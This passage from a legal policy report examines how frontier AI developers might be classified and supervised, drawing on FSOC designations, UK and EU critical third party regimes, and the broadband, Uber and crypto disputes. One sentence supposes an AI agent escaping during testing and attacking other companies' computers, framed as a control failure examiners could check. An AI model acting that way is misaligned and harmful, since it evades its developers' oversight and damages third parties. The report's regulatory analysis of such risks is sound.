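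The eCFR's *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto* sets a similar revenue test, which limits the Act's special procedure for winding up a failing financial company, so a bankrupt frontier developer would go through the ordinary bankruptcy courts.

### MetLife's challenge

The Council has designated only four companies under section 113, three of them insurers. It named MetLife, the last of the four, in December 2014, with only the Council's insurance expert voting against. MetLife sued, and on March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington found three main faults in the designation and set it aside in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

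The first concerned the Council's own 2012 guidance, which said it would consider both how vulnerable a company was to financial distress and how much damage that distress would do. With MetLife, the Council assumed the distress and considered only the damage. Collyer held that an agency may change its approach but must acknowledge and explain the change, and the Council had denied making one.

The Council's estimate of the damage was also too vague. It described how losses could spread to firms that dealt with MetLife, but did not establish how large those losses would be or whether they would seriously weaken anyone. Finally, the Council refused to consider the cost of designation to MetLife, which the company had put in the billions. The Act tells the Council to consider any risk-related factors it deems "appropriate", and the Supreme Court had held a year earlier, in an air pollution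 case, that an agency cannot ordinarily call a rule appropriate while ignoring its cost.

The government appealed, but after a change of administration the two sides agreed in January 2018 to drop the case, so no appeals court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. The other companies left the category without winning in court.

| Company | Designated | Left the category | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council found that it had become smaller and less of a threat |
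| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It sold much of its business and relied less on short-term borrowing |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council reassessed the effects of its failure and found no threat |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Collyer set the designation aside |

GE Capital's exit suggests that designation can work even though it is temporary, because the company made itself safer to escape it. In MetLife's case, the Council could not satisfy a judge even though it had insurers' long record of losses and failures to draw on. A regulator would find it harder to estimate how likely a frontier developer is to fail, or what its failure would cost, because none has failed yet. A new statute could avoid some of this difficulty by stating that the regulator need not predict how likely failure is.

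### A higher bar for the next designation

The Council's guidance has changed with the party in power. It adopted Collyer's approach in 2019, removed the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of likelihood in 2023, and voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose restoring both. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) links these two parts of the proposal to the *MetLife* ruling.

Under the proposal, the Council would also first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky practice across the whole market, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. The definition of a threat would become stricter, requiring severe damage to the wider economy, whereas under the 2023 approach it is enough that an event could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. A company under consideration would also learn what it could change to avoid designation.

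The Council had not adopted the proposal by its July 15 meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it at the September meeting. The 2023 guidance is more permissive, but the Council has not used it to designate any company. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, examined the period from December 2019 to July 2024 in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The Council's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter, but it never met in that period because the Council had selected no company for it to consider.

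This Council would therefore probably not designate a frontier developer even if the 85% test were amended. It has an AI working group, but FedScoop reports that the Council recommended in its latest annual report using the group to find "regulatory impediments" that keep financial firms from adopting AI.

### Examining a bank's suppliers

Even without designation, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American bank regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did it on its own premises. The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. A model that summarises loan applications or flags suspicious payments seems to fit that description, so regulators can probably examine a developer's work for banks already. In 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia that banks used.

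A separate rule, in force since 2022, requires suppliers of these services to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a computer incident that disrupts the service for four hours or more.

This power covers particular services, not the whole company. Examiners could ask how a developer protects a bank's data, tests new versions of a model and recovers from outages. They could not set its capital requirements, and they would have little basis for inspecting a training run unrelated to banks. A bank may also buy a model through a cloud company, which makes the developer a supplier to the bank's supplier. The credit union regulator lacks a comparable power, and bank examinations do not protect a hospital that depends on the same model.

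### Britain's critical third parties

Britain explicitly regulates companies that supply services to financial firms. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if the failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The supplier does not have to be a financial company, so the law avoids the restriction that keeps AI developers out of section 113 of the US Dodd-Frank Act.

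The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four cloud providers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

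The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share supervision. Their rules set requirements that a designated supplier must meet for its critical services.

- Map the people, technology and subcontractors that each service depends on.
- Test every year whether it could keep the service going through a severe but plausible disruption, and rehearse its plan for handling incidents.
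- Report serious incidents to the supervisors and to the financial firms affected.
- Assess its own compliance every year and send the supervisors the result.
- Prepare for the service to end, including how it would return customers' data.

The supervisors can demand information, commission an expert review or direct a supplier to act. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can publicly censure it or limit the services it provides to financial firms. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and preparing for a breakdown in service.

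Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine designated providers. Google is included only through its cloud subsidiary and only for specific services. The regime may still affect some frontier models indirectly, because banks can buy them through a designated cloud provider, which must map its own suppliers. Banks that buy access directly from a developer don't get this protection.

The case for designating a developer is growing. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material came from outside suppliers, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Critical dependence on suppliers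 was a high or severe concern for 40%, a share that respondents expected to reach 63% within three years.

These figures do not show that British finance depends on one developer, because a system from an outside supplier may be a small company's fraud detector with no frontier model in it. CMS's *BoE/FCA* reports that in the 2024 survey, which measured concentration more directly, the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named but only 44% of the model providers. The AI Consortium, a public-private group that the Bank and the FCA set up, has been studying dependence on a small number of model providers. It was due to report later in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

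Members of Parliament have accused the authorities of waiting to see what happens with AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her April *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The designations in July and November have made her position easier to defend, though none covered a specialist AI company.

The Treasury could designate a developer under existing law, but the rules would need some adaptation. A cloud outage is easy to notice, but a model can keep answering after an update makes it misjudge a certain kind of loan, and many banks could repeat the mistake for weeks. The developer would need to test the quality of the model's answers as well as whether the service was running. Banks would also need to know how long they could keep using the old version.

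### Europe's list

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also covers critical technology suppliers to finance. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose these suppliers based on how many financial firms depend on them, how important those firms are, and how easily the firms could switch to another supplier. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, none of which is a specialist AI developer. Like Britain's, it includes Bloomberg and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but it also extends to telecommunications companies such as Orange and consultancies such as Accenture.

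One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can request documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks suspend their use of the service. The direct fines are for obstructing the overseer, such as by withholding documents. They can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, that is about $1.1 million a day and $200 million in all.

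The largest suppliers are American, which weakens this oversight. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there, but regulators can inspect its premises abroad only if it consents and the foreign authorities do not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. A developer that trains and runs its models in the United States would pose the same problem. Regulators would gain some influence by threatening to cut it off from European banks, but carrying out the threat would cause the disruption the law exists to prevent.

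### A council for technology

The British and European regimes protect finance, but a hospital, a water company or a tax office may depend on the same model. *Systemically Important Technology*, an article by the legal scholars Kevin Werbach and David Zaring in the *Texas Law Review*, proposed a wider American version. Regulators would use their criteria for financial firms to identify "systemically important network institutions" and would scrutinise them more closely. A Technology Stability Oversight Council, modelled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, would bring technology regulators together to look for shared risks.

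Werbach and Zaring argue that disputes over big technology companies have focused on speech, privacy and monopoly, and have neglected what happens if one of those companies fails. They also warn that a company's size is a poor guide to how much others depend on it. At the start of 2021, Zoom was far smaller than Amazon or Google, with about 4,400 employees and annual revenue of $2.65 billion, yet schools, universities and businesses had come to depend on its video calls within weeks of the start of the pandemic. An AI developer could become essential just as quickly after releasing a better model.

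The criteria for systemic importance include size, connections to other firms, how easily customers could find a substitute, and leverage, which for a bank means borrowing. Frontier developers score high on the first two. Substitutes are easier to find, since a business can often move to another company's model, although it has to test its software again and a rival might not have enough computing power to take all the customers at once. For developers, leverage would have to cover more than borrowing, because a developer may have little ordinary debt but owe years of promised payments for data centres whether or not its revenue grows.

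Werbach and Zaring say that financial regulation passed a stern test during the pandemic. Banks did hold up, with enormous support from the Federal Reserve and Congress. But the Council had no company under section 113 supervision by then, so the pandemic provides little evidence about the part of the model they want to copy. A technology council would also start with less to coordinate. Most members of the financial council already had their own inspectors and rulebooks. No American technology regulator routinely examines the finances and internal controls of a company like OpenAI, so Congress would have to give some agency that job.

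Such an agency would have a reason to examine a developer's internal operations before a product went on sale. Most of the other categories give regulators no such reason. An AI agent that escapes during testing and attacks other companies' computers is a failure of internal control, and examiners could ask how the developer isolates its tests and who can stop them. Their authority would need to cover such dangers as well as outages, because a developer with plenty of capital and a reliable service can still train a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

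### Would designation promise a rescue?

Critics of designation say that investors take it as a sign that the government will not allow a company to fail. They argue that lenders then charge designated companies less and smaller rivals more, and that managers take bigger risks because taxpayers may bear the losses. Congress, however, made it one of the Council's statutory purposes to end the expectation that the government will shield investors in large firms from losses.

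Government bailouts are a sensitive subject for AI companies, as OpenAI found in November 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested to the Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's investments. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and that Sam Altman withdrew the idea. Altman wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, "we should fail", and that other companies would keep serving customers. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* describes Friar's remark as misunderstood.

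People can expect a government rescue of a company that has not been designated systemically important. Nobody had designated OpenAI, but its size and its contracts with other businesses created that expectation. Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment firm PGIM, told Axios that competitors are buying chips partly for fear of falling behind OpenAI, and that they might cut their orders if it ran into trouble. Chips also serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so falling demand would reduce what lenders could recover, and some of the loans would go bad. Even so, Singh did not expect the government to step in.

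Under the financial rules, regulators could most obviously act on Singh's concern by supervising the lending. Bank supervisors can already limit how much a bank lends against chips that may soon be obsolete, and the Council's activities-based approach was designed for practices that many firms share. Private credit funds are harder to supervise. Holding more capital would make OpenAI less likely to fail, but it would not protect a lender whose borrower had bought too many chips for someone else.

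Leicht gives three reasons why a rescue would be unlikely. Governments save companies for their jobs or strategic value, but OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would cast doubt on AI's value. Other companies could take over its data centres and staff. And AI is unpopular, so a politician would lose support for saving it. These reasons are plausible, but governments have changed their minds in a crisis before. The US government let Lehman fail in September 2008 and rescued AIG the next day. Leicht also points out that a developer can benefit from merely seeming too big to fail, because this reassures partners and lenders. An official label might strengthen that impression.

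Companies designated under section 113 seem not to have thought designation was worth having. MetLife went to court to have its designation removed, and GE Capital sold businesses to end its own. A valuable promise of rescue would have given them a reason to stay designated. This evidence is not conclusive, because the promise might have been worth something but less than the cost of the duties that came with designation.

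Whether designation leads investors to expect a rescue depends on what comes with it. Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, for firms that settle payments and trades, lets designated firms hold accounts at the Federal Reserve and, in exceptional circumstances, borrow from it. Investors could reasonably expect those firms to get help. Britain's critical third parties get no such access, and their supervisors aim to keep certain services running rather than to keep the company solvent. Designating a developer on British terms would therefore give investors little reason to expect a rescue. An American statute on capital and bankruptcy would create a greater risk that they expect one, but Congress could reduce that risk by denying designated developers emergency lending and requiring a credible plan for transferring their customers to another provider.

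## How broadband, ride-hailing and crypto-assets were classified

A regulator or judge who classifies a frontier developer as a utility, carrier, platform or bank is applying rules that legislators wrote for other businesses. Regulators and judges have done the same with broadband, ride-hailing and crypto-assets. The American dispute over broadband lasted more than twenty years, and the European case against Uber took about three. The American dispute over crypto-assets is only partly settled.

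### Broadband between two definitions

The dispute was about which of two mutually exclusive categories, added to the Communications Act in 1996, covers internet access. A company that transmits users' information unchanged, for a fee, sells a telecommunications service and is a common carrier. A company that offers capabilities such as storing, processing or retrieving information sells an information service, and the FCC has little power over it.

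Broadband has features of both a carrier service and an information service. The provider carries data between the customer and a website unchanged, but it also looks up web addresses and stores copies of popular pages, and in the early years it usually supplied email. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable companies sold all this as a single product, which it classified as an information service. Brand X, a small Californian internet provider, challenged the decision in court because carrier status might have forced cable companies to let it use their lines.

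The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Brand X in 2005, by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that it was unclear what a cable company "offers", since nobody says that a car dealer also offers engines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that delivers pizzas but denies that it offers delivery. The majority did not have to decide which reading was better, because under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if it would have read it differently. The Court added that the FCC could later change its reading if it gave adequate reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

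The label soon came to control a different issue, net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful content or favour some websites over others. The FCC issued voluntary guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, as Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* recounts. An appeals court overturned that attempt. In 2010 the FCC adopted formal rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination but did not change the label, and Verizon sued.

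In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the FCC's concern that broadband providers had reasons to discriminate. But it struck down the rules against blocking and discrimination because they imposed a carrier's duties on companies the FCC had not classified as carriers. A rule requiring providers to disclose how they manage traffic survived, since disclosure is not a carrier's duty. To restore the other rules, the FCC had to reclassify providers as carriers, which it did whenever Democrats held the majority.

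| FCC decision | Majority on the FCC | Label for broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Republican | Information service | Upheld in 2005 |
| 2015 | Democratic | Telecommunications service | Upheld in 2016 |
| 2017 | Republican | Information service | Mostly upheld in 2019 |
| 2024 | Democratic | Telecommunications service | Struck down in 2025 |

The Communications Act lets the FCC waive carrier rules it considers unnecessary. In its 2015 order, the FCC waived many of them, including the duty to file prices and the line-sharing duty that Brand X had wanted. It therefore needed carrier status mainly as a legal basis for a few neutrality rules. An agency that applied carrier or utility status to AI developers would want a similar power to waive rules that didn't fit.

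### Loper Bright and the last word

The courts upheld contradictory readings of the same statute because *Chevron* required them to accept an agency's reading of unclear text if it was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, two months after the FCC last reclassified broadband. Judges must now use their independent judgment to find the best meaning of a statute. They may learn from an agency's experience, but they no longer have to accept its reading just because the text is unclear.

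The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the 2024 order that August, before it took effect, and struck it down on January 2, 2025 (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025, *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*). The court noted that *Loper Bright* allowed it to "end the FCC's vacillations". It focused on the words "offering a capability" and reasoned that a broadband provider sells an information service because it gives customers the capability to reach social media, shops and other content.

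The broadband companies had argued that *Brand X* settled the matter in their favour. The judges disagreed, because *Loper Bright* had preserved earlier rulings only on "specific agency actions", and *Brand X* was about a different FCC order. For other agencies, this means that an old victory under *Chevron* may protect an old rule but not a new one based on the same theory. The advocacy groups that had defended the order decided in 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

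The decision leaves the FCC without a general role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, as Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains. States still regulate the companies. California, Washington and New York have their own neutrality rules, and courts have held that the FCC cannot override state law in an area where it has no authority itself. New York also caps the price of basic broadband for poor households, at $15 a month for the slower of two plans. The federal category that the providers escaped had never capped their prices. A federal appeals court upheld New York's law in 2024, partly because broadband was then an information service.

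The Sixth Circuit's reading also makes it harder for the FCC to reach frontier developers. If a company that moves data unchanged sells an information service, a company whose model generates new text almost certainly does too. More generally, an agency that tries to fit developers into an old statute can no longer rely on vague wording and must persuade a court that its reading is the best one. Its reasoning must also survive the kind of review that overturned MetLife's designation. Congress can still delegate the choice, because under *Loper Bright* a statute may expressly give an agency discretion. A law that told a regulator to designate developers by stated criteria would therefore leave it some room for judgment.

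### Did carrier status reduce investment?

Opponents of carrier status said it would discourage companies from building networks. Economists have studied this for years and still disagree.

George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a research group critical of the rules, compared American telecommunications investment with investment in other industries. According to Benton's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, he found that telecommunications investment was 20% to 30% lower than he would have expected between 2011 and 2015, a shortfall of $30 billion to $40 billion a year. Actual investment averaged $126 billion a year. But Ford counted from when carrier status entered the debate, and broadband remained an information service until 2015, so for most of that period he was measuring the effect of the threat of reclassification. His estimate also depends on his choice of comparison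 industries, which had their own reasons to grow after the 2008 recession.

Christopher Hooton's *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* detected no effect on new capital spending from the rule changes of 2010, 2015 and 2017, as Quartz reported in *Researcher says the FCC's central argument for repealing net neutrality*. His data covered 8,577 companies, 270 of them in telecommunications, from 2009 to 2018. The Phoenix Center replied that Hooton was also chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group for companies such as Google and Facebook that wanted broadband providers to be classified as carriers. An earlier study of his had relied partly on investment forecasts, a method he called "flawed", according to InsideSources. He had also warned that companies plan networks years ahead, so the 2015 results should be read with caution.

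Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022), in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, used a narrower measure, counting newly installed fibre connections in 32 OECD countries from 2000 to 2021. Simply comparing countries with and without neutrality rules could mislead, because governments might adopt the rules for reasons connected with the state of their networks. The team therefore used political factors, such as the governing parties' orientation and how many other countries already had rules, to predict which countries would adopt them, and then tested whether predicted adoption was associated with less new fibre. They found a strong negative effect on fibre installation. They did not claim that neutrality rules make a country worse off overall, since cheaper or better online services might outweigh slower construction.

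The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Hooton used total capital spending, which includes mobile masts, vehicles and repairs that neutrality rules hardly affect, and so could have missed a fall in fibre investment. Briglauer and colleagues avoid that problem, but their method works only if politics affects fibre investment solely through neutrality rules, and governments of different parties may also subsidise fibre differently. The FCC's claim that its rules had helped investment has weak support too. Thomas Hazlett and Joshua Wright examined the growth the FCC credited to earlier rules and found the connection tenuous at best, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Effect of Regulation on Broadband Markets* (2017).

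Strict neutrality rules probably slowed fibre investment somewhat, but the American evidence cannot show how much, because no regime lasted long enough. The FCC repealed the 2015 rules in less than three years. Predicting how a new legal category would affect spending on AI will be even harder, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare and spending has risen very fast for other reasons.

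### Ride-hailing: Uber and Airbnb in Luxembourg

In October 2014 Élite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, sued Uber for unfair competition. Uber's app connected passengers with non-professional drivers who used their own cars, and neither the company nor the drivers had the licences that taxi law required. According to Durri, Uber argued that its app was only a technical platform. The Spanish judge thought the case depended on a question of EU law and referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

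The rival labels were "information society service" and "service in the field of transport". An information society service is one that a company normally provides for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's request. EU law protects such services from most national restrictions, so Barcelona could not easily have demanded a licence if that label had applied. Transport services lack that protection, and because the EU had no common rules for urban taxis, each country could regulate them as it wished.

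In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (December 2017), the EU Court of Justice classified Uber's service as transport. It accepted that an app that merely connects drivers and passengers would normally be an information society service, but found that Uber did more. Without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have found them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and exercised some control over the quality of the cars and the behaviour of the drivers, whom it could exclude. The court therefore treated the app as part of a larger service whose main component was transport.

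Airbnb's case reached the same court two years later, and the company won. A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence French law required. The judges applied the Uber test and found that Airbnb provided an information society service. Its website was useful in its own right as a tool for finding and comparing places to stay, and hosts had plenty of other ways to find guests, some long established. Airbnb also did not set or cap rents. It offered hosts insurance, payment services and a price-estimating tool, but the court treated these as extras, according to its press release, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019). In 2020 the court classified a Romanian app the same way. The app connected passengers with taxi drivers who already had licences and set their own fares.

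### Decisive control over a model's behaviour

The test distinguishes a company that introduces two parties from one that effectively runs the service they exchange. A frontier developer's products can be compared with Uber's and Airbnb's on this basis. The underlying service is whatever the model helps to provide, such as tutoring or legal advice.

| | Uber | Airbnb | Consumer assistant | Model access for businesses |
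|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the underlying service exist without the company? | Not with these drivers | Yes, hosts had other channels | No, the model writes the reply | Often, because the business can change models |
| Who sets the price the user pays? | Uber, at least the maximum | The host | The developer | The business |
| Who controls quality? | Uber, partly | Mainly the host | The developer, through training and filters | Both, because the business adds instructions and documents |
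| Who can exclude a supplier? | Uber | Airbnb, but it did not select hosts | There is no separate supplier | The developer can cut off the business |

A consumer assistant is less of an intermediary than Uber was, because Uber depended on drivers, while no lawyer is involved when an assistant explains a user's rights in a divorce. If a country lets only qualified people give individual legal advice, the developer could not easily avoid the rule by calling itself a technical platform. It could still argue that the assistant gives general information, which most such rules allow.

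Model access is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital builds a tool on a developer's model to decide which patients should see a doctor first. The developer has shaped how the model answers medical questions, and may restrict how the hospital uses it through a usage policy. But the hospital chooses the patients, sets prices and can switch to a competitor's model. The court in the Airbnb case emphasised control over price and the selection of hosts. Under that approach, the developer would probably be supplying software to a health service rather than running one.

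The judges accepted "a certain control" over quality as enough for decisive influence, although Uber didn't control how each driver braked. A developer that tests a model, adjusts its answers and filters the output has at least that much control, even if training only makes some replies more likely than others. Developers have a much better argument that they lack decisive influence when anyone can download the model's weights, since they then lose any say over prices, instructions or users. The argument also has some force for a model on a customer's closed system, as with Claude on American military networks, where Anthropic could not see or change what the model did.

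If model access is an information society service and the developer is established in Ireland, another EU country may restrict the service only for reasons such as public security, health or consumer protection. That country must normally notify the European Commission and ask Ireland to act first. France had notified nobody of its law requiring estate agents to hold a licence, so Airbnb did not need one. In 2023 the court went further and held that a country cannot use this exception for a general law that covers a whole class of services. A single EU country would therefore struggle to require a licence from a frontier developer based in another.

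Under a control test, a company can also stay in a more lightly regulated category by controlling less. Uber might have avoided transport law by letting drivers set their own fares and never checking their cars, which is unlikely to have made passengers safer. If European judges used decisive influence to decide a developer's duties, the developer would have a reason to stop monitoring how its business customers use the model. A legislature could avoid this by imposing some duties on developers regardless of how their service is classified.

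### Crypto-assets: oranges and tokens

A crypto-asset, or token, is a digital unit of value recorded on a shared ledger that many computers maintain. In the United States, the main dispute has been whether tokens are securities, like company shares, or commodities, like wheat and gold. Anyone who sells a security to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information, unless an exemption applies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises trading in futures and can sue over fraud in commodities, but it doesn't license exchanges that only sell commodities for immediate delivery. A token that was not a security could therefore trade without any federal agency routinely supervising the exchange.

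The test for the less obvious kinds of security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange trees. The W.J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida grove to visitors, most of whom also hired a sister company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The buyers shared the profits without farming anything. The Court held that these deals were "investment contracts", which Congress had listed among the kinds of security. An investment contract has the following elements:

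- someone invests money,
- in a common enterprise,
- and expects profits that will come from the efforts of others.

In 2017 the SEC applied this test to tokens sold by an online investment fund called The DAO and concluded that they were securities. For the next several years it developed its position mostly by suing companies. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) acknowledges that critics, including some SEC commissioners, called this "regulation by enforcement".

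The best-known suit began in December 2020, when the SEC accused Ripple Labs of selling a token called XRP without registration. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, of the federal district court in Manhattan, held that Ripple's sales of $728 million of XRP to institutions under written contracts were investment contracts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SDNY's Ripple Decision Could Have a Rippling Effect on SEC Enforcement Actions*. She held that Ripple's sales to the public through exchanges were not, because buyers there did not know whose tokens they were getting. Ripple's sales made up less than 1% of XRP trading, as Blockworks' *Judge rules in SEC case vs Ripple* notes, so most buyers' money never went to the company. She also wrote that the token is "not in and of itself" an investment contract, a statement that Holland & Knight (2023) called singularly important.

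Her ruling protected institutions but not the public, an odd result because securities law exists largely to protect ordinary investors. Eighteen days later, Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same courthouse, rejected her distinction in a case about a different token. Both sides in the Ripple case appealed after the first judge fined the company $125 million in 2024, but they dropped their appeals in August 2025. The case had taken more than four and a half years, and it ended without an appeals court ruling that might have settled the judges' disagreement.

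Torres's central idea, that the label "security" applies to a sale and not to the thing sold, has lasted better than her distinction between buyers. Under this approach, the same token can be part of a security in one sale and an ordinary asset in the next. The Ninth Circuit similarly treated AT&T as a common carrier for only some of its services.

### From enforcement to statute

The SEC's position changed with the administration. In January 2025, a day after President Trump took office, its acting chairman set up a task force to write clearer rules, and the agency soon dropped several of its largest lawsuits against crypto companies. In March 2026 it published an interpretation, with guidance from the CFTC, that sorts tokens into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and securities. Only tokens in the last category are themselves securities, although a company can still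 sell another kind of token as part of an investment contract.

The SEC proposed special rules for such sales in August 2026. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has described the old approach as forcing a "square peg in a round hole", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from "Regulation by Enforcement"*. Under the proposal, a start-up could raise $5 million over four years without full registration, and a larger project could raise up to $75 million a year. A company could also leave the category by certifying that it had finished or permanently stopped the work it promised buyers. None of this was yet in force in August, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026).

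Congress created a new category for one kind of token, the payment stablecoin, in the GENIUS Act of July 2025. Issuers of these coins promise to redeem them for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. They must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury bills or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and report on those reserves every month. Bank regulators or state agencies supervise the issuers. The Act explicitly excludes stablecoins from approved issuers from the definitions of both security and commodity. It takes effect by January 2027.

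A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, would settle the question for most other tokens and divide oversight of the market between the SEC and the CFTC. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025. On September 15, 2026, a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that every Democrat and four Republicans voted against it. The bill itself remains pending, because the vote was only on whether to take it up. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that it had still not passed by mid-November. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that DefiLlama Research and the crypto exchange Bybit, in a study, judged passage possible but unlikely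 before the new Congress meets on January 3. If the bill does not pass by then, its supporters will have to start again in both houses.

### Why some labels lasted

Uber's classification has lasted since 2017, partly because a single court has the final say on EU law and a change of government cannot reverse its rulings. Uber could also comply with transport law by switching to licensed drivers, as it had already done in much of Europe before the ruling. Airbnb's classification has lasted too. It spared Airbnb from needing an estate agent's licence, but it did not prevent governments from writing new rules for hosts and booking sites. Cities regulated the hosts, which the court allowed in 2020. In 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that requires booking sites to share data with public authorities and display hosts' registration numbers. It has applied since May 2026.

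Broadband's label changed with each administration because the statute had only two labels, with very different consequences, and the president's party usually controls the FCC. Under *Chevron*, the courts accepted whichever label the FCC chose. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, so such changes should become rarer. But it doesn't stop an agency from changing whom it sues, which is mainly how the SEC changed direction on crypto-assets in 2025. A later SEC could withdraw the March 2026 interpretation and start suing again. Courts would then decide what the law means, but only in the cases that someone brings.

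A more stable classification is not always better. The Sixth Circuit settled the dispute over broadband by interpreting a 1996 definition, and the United States now has no federal net neutrality rules, whether or not most people want them. Congress could change this with a one-page law, but in more than twenty years none of its members' bills on the issue has become law. Some would have set basic neutrality rules without carrier status, and others would have imposed full carrier status.

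Lawmakers have done better with narrow categories. A stablecoin is easy to define, its main risk is that the issuer may be unable to redeem it, and issuers wanted a legal status that would reassure customers. Even so, the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, came eight years after the SEC's report on The DAO. The broader CLARITY Act, which would divide the crypto industry between two agencies, has stalled.

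California classified ride-hailing much faster. In September 2013, little more than a year after Lyft began offering rides in private cars, the state's utilities commission created a category called "transportation network company". Companies in this category had to get a permit, run criminal background checks on drivers, have vehicles inspected and carry a million dollars of insurance for each accident. Most other states later passed similar laws. The commission could act quickly because it already had authority over passenger carriers and only had to add a new class. No American agency had comparable authority over frontier developers when they appeared, so states that wanted a category for them had to pass statutes.

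## A category written for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes written for frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act has a comparable category for the most capable models. A legislature that writes a new category can choose any test for who falls into it. All four laws start from training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to regulate companies rather than models, would instead use a measure such as research spending.

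### Why training compute became a poor measure

Developers count training compute in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, after about 17 trillion tokens.

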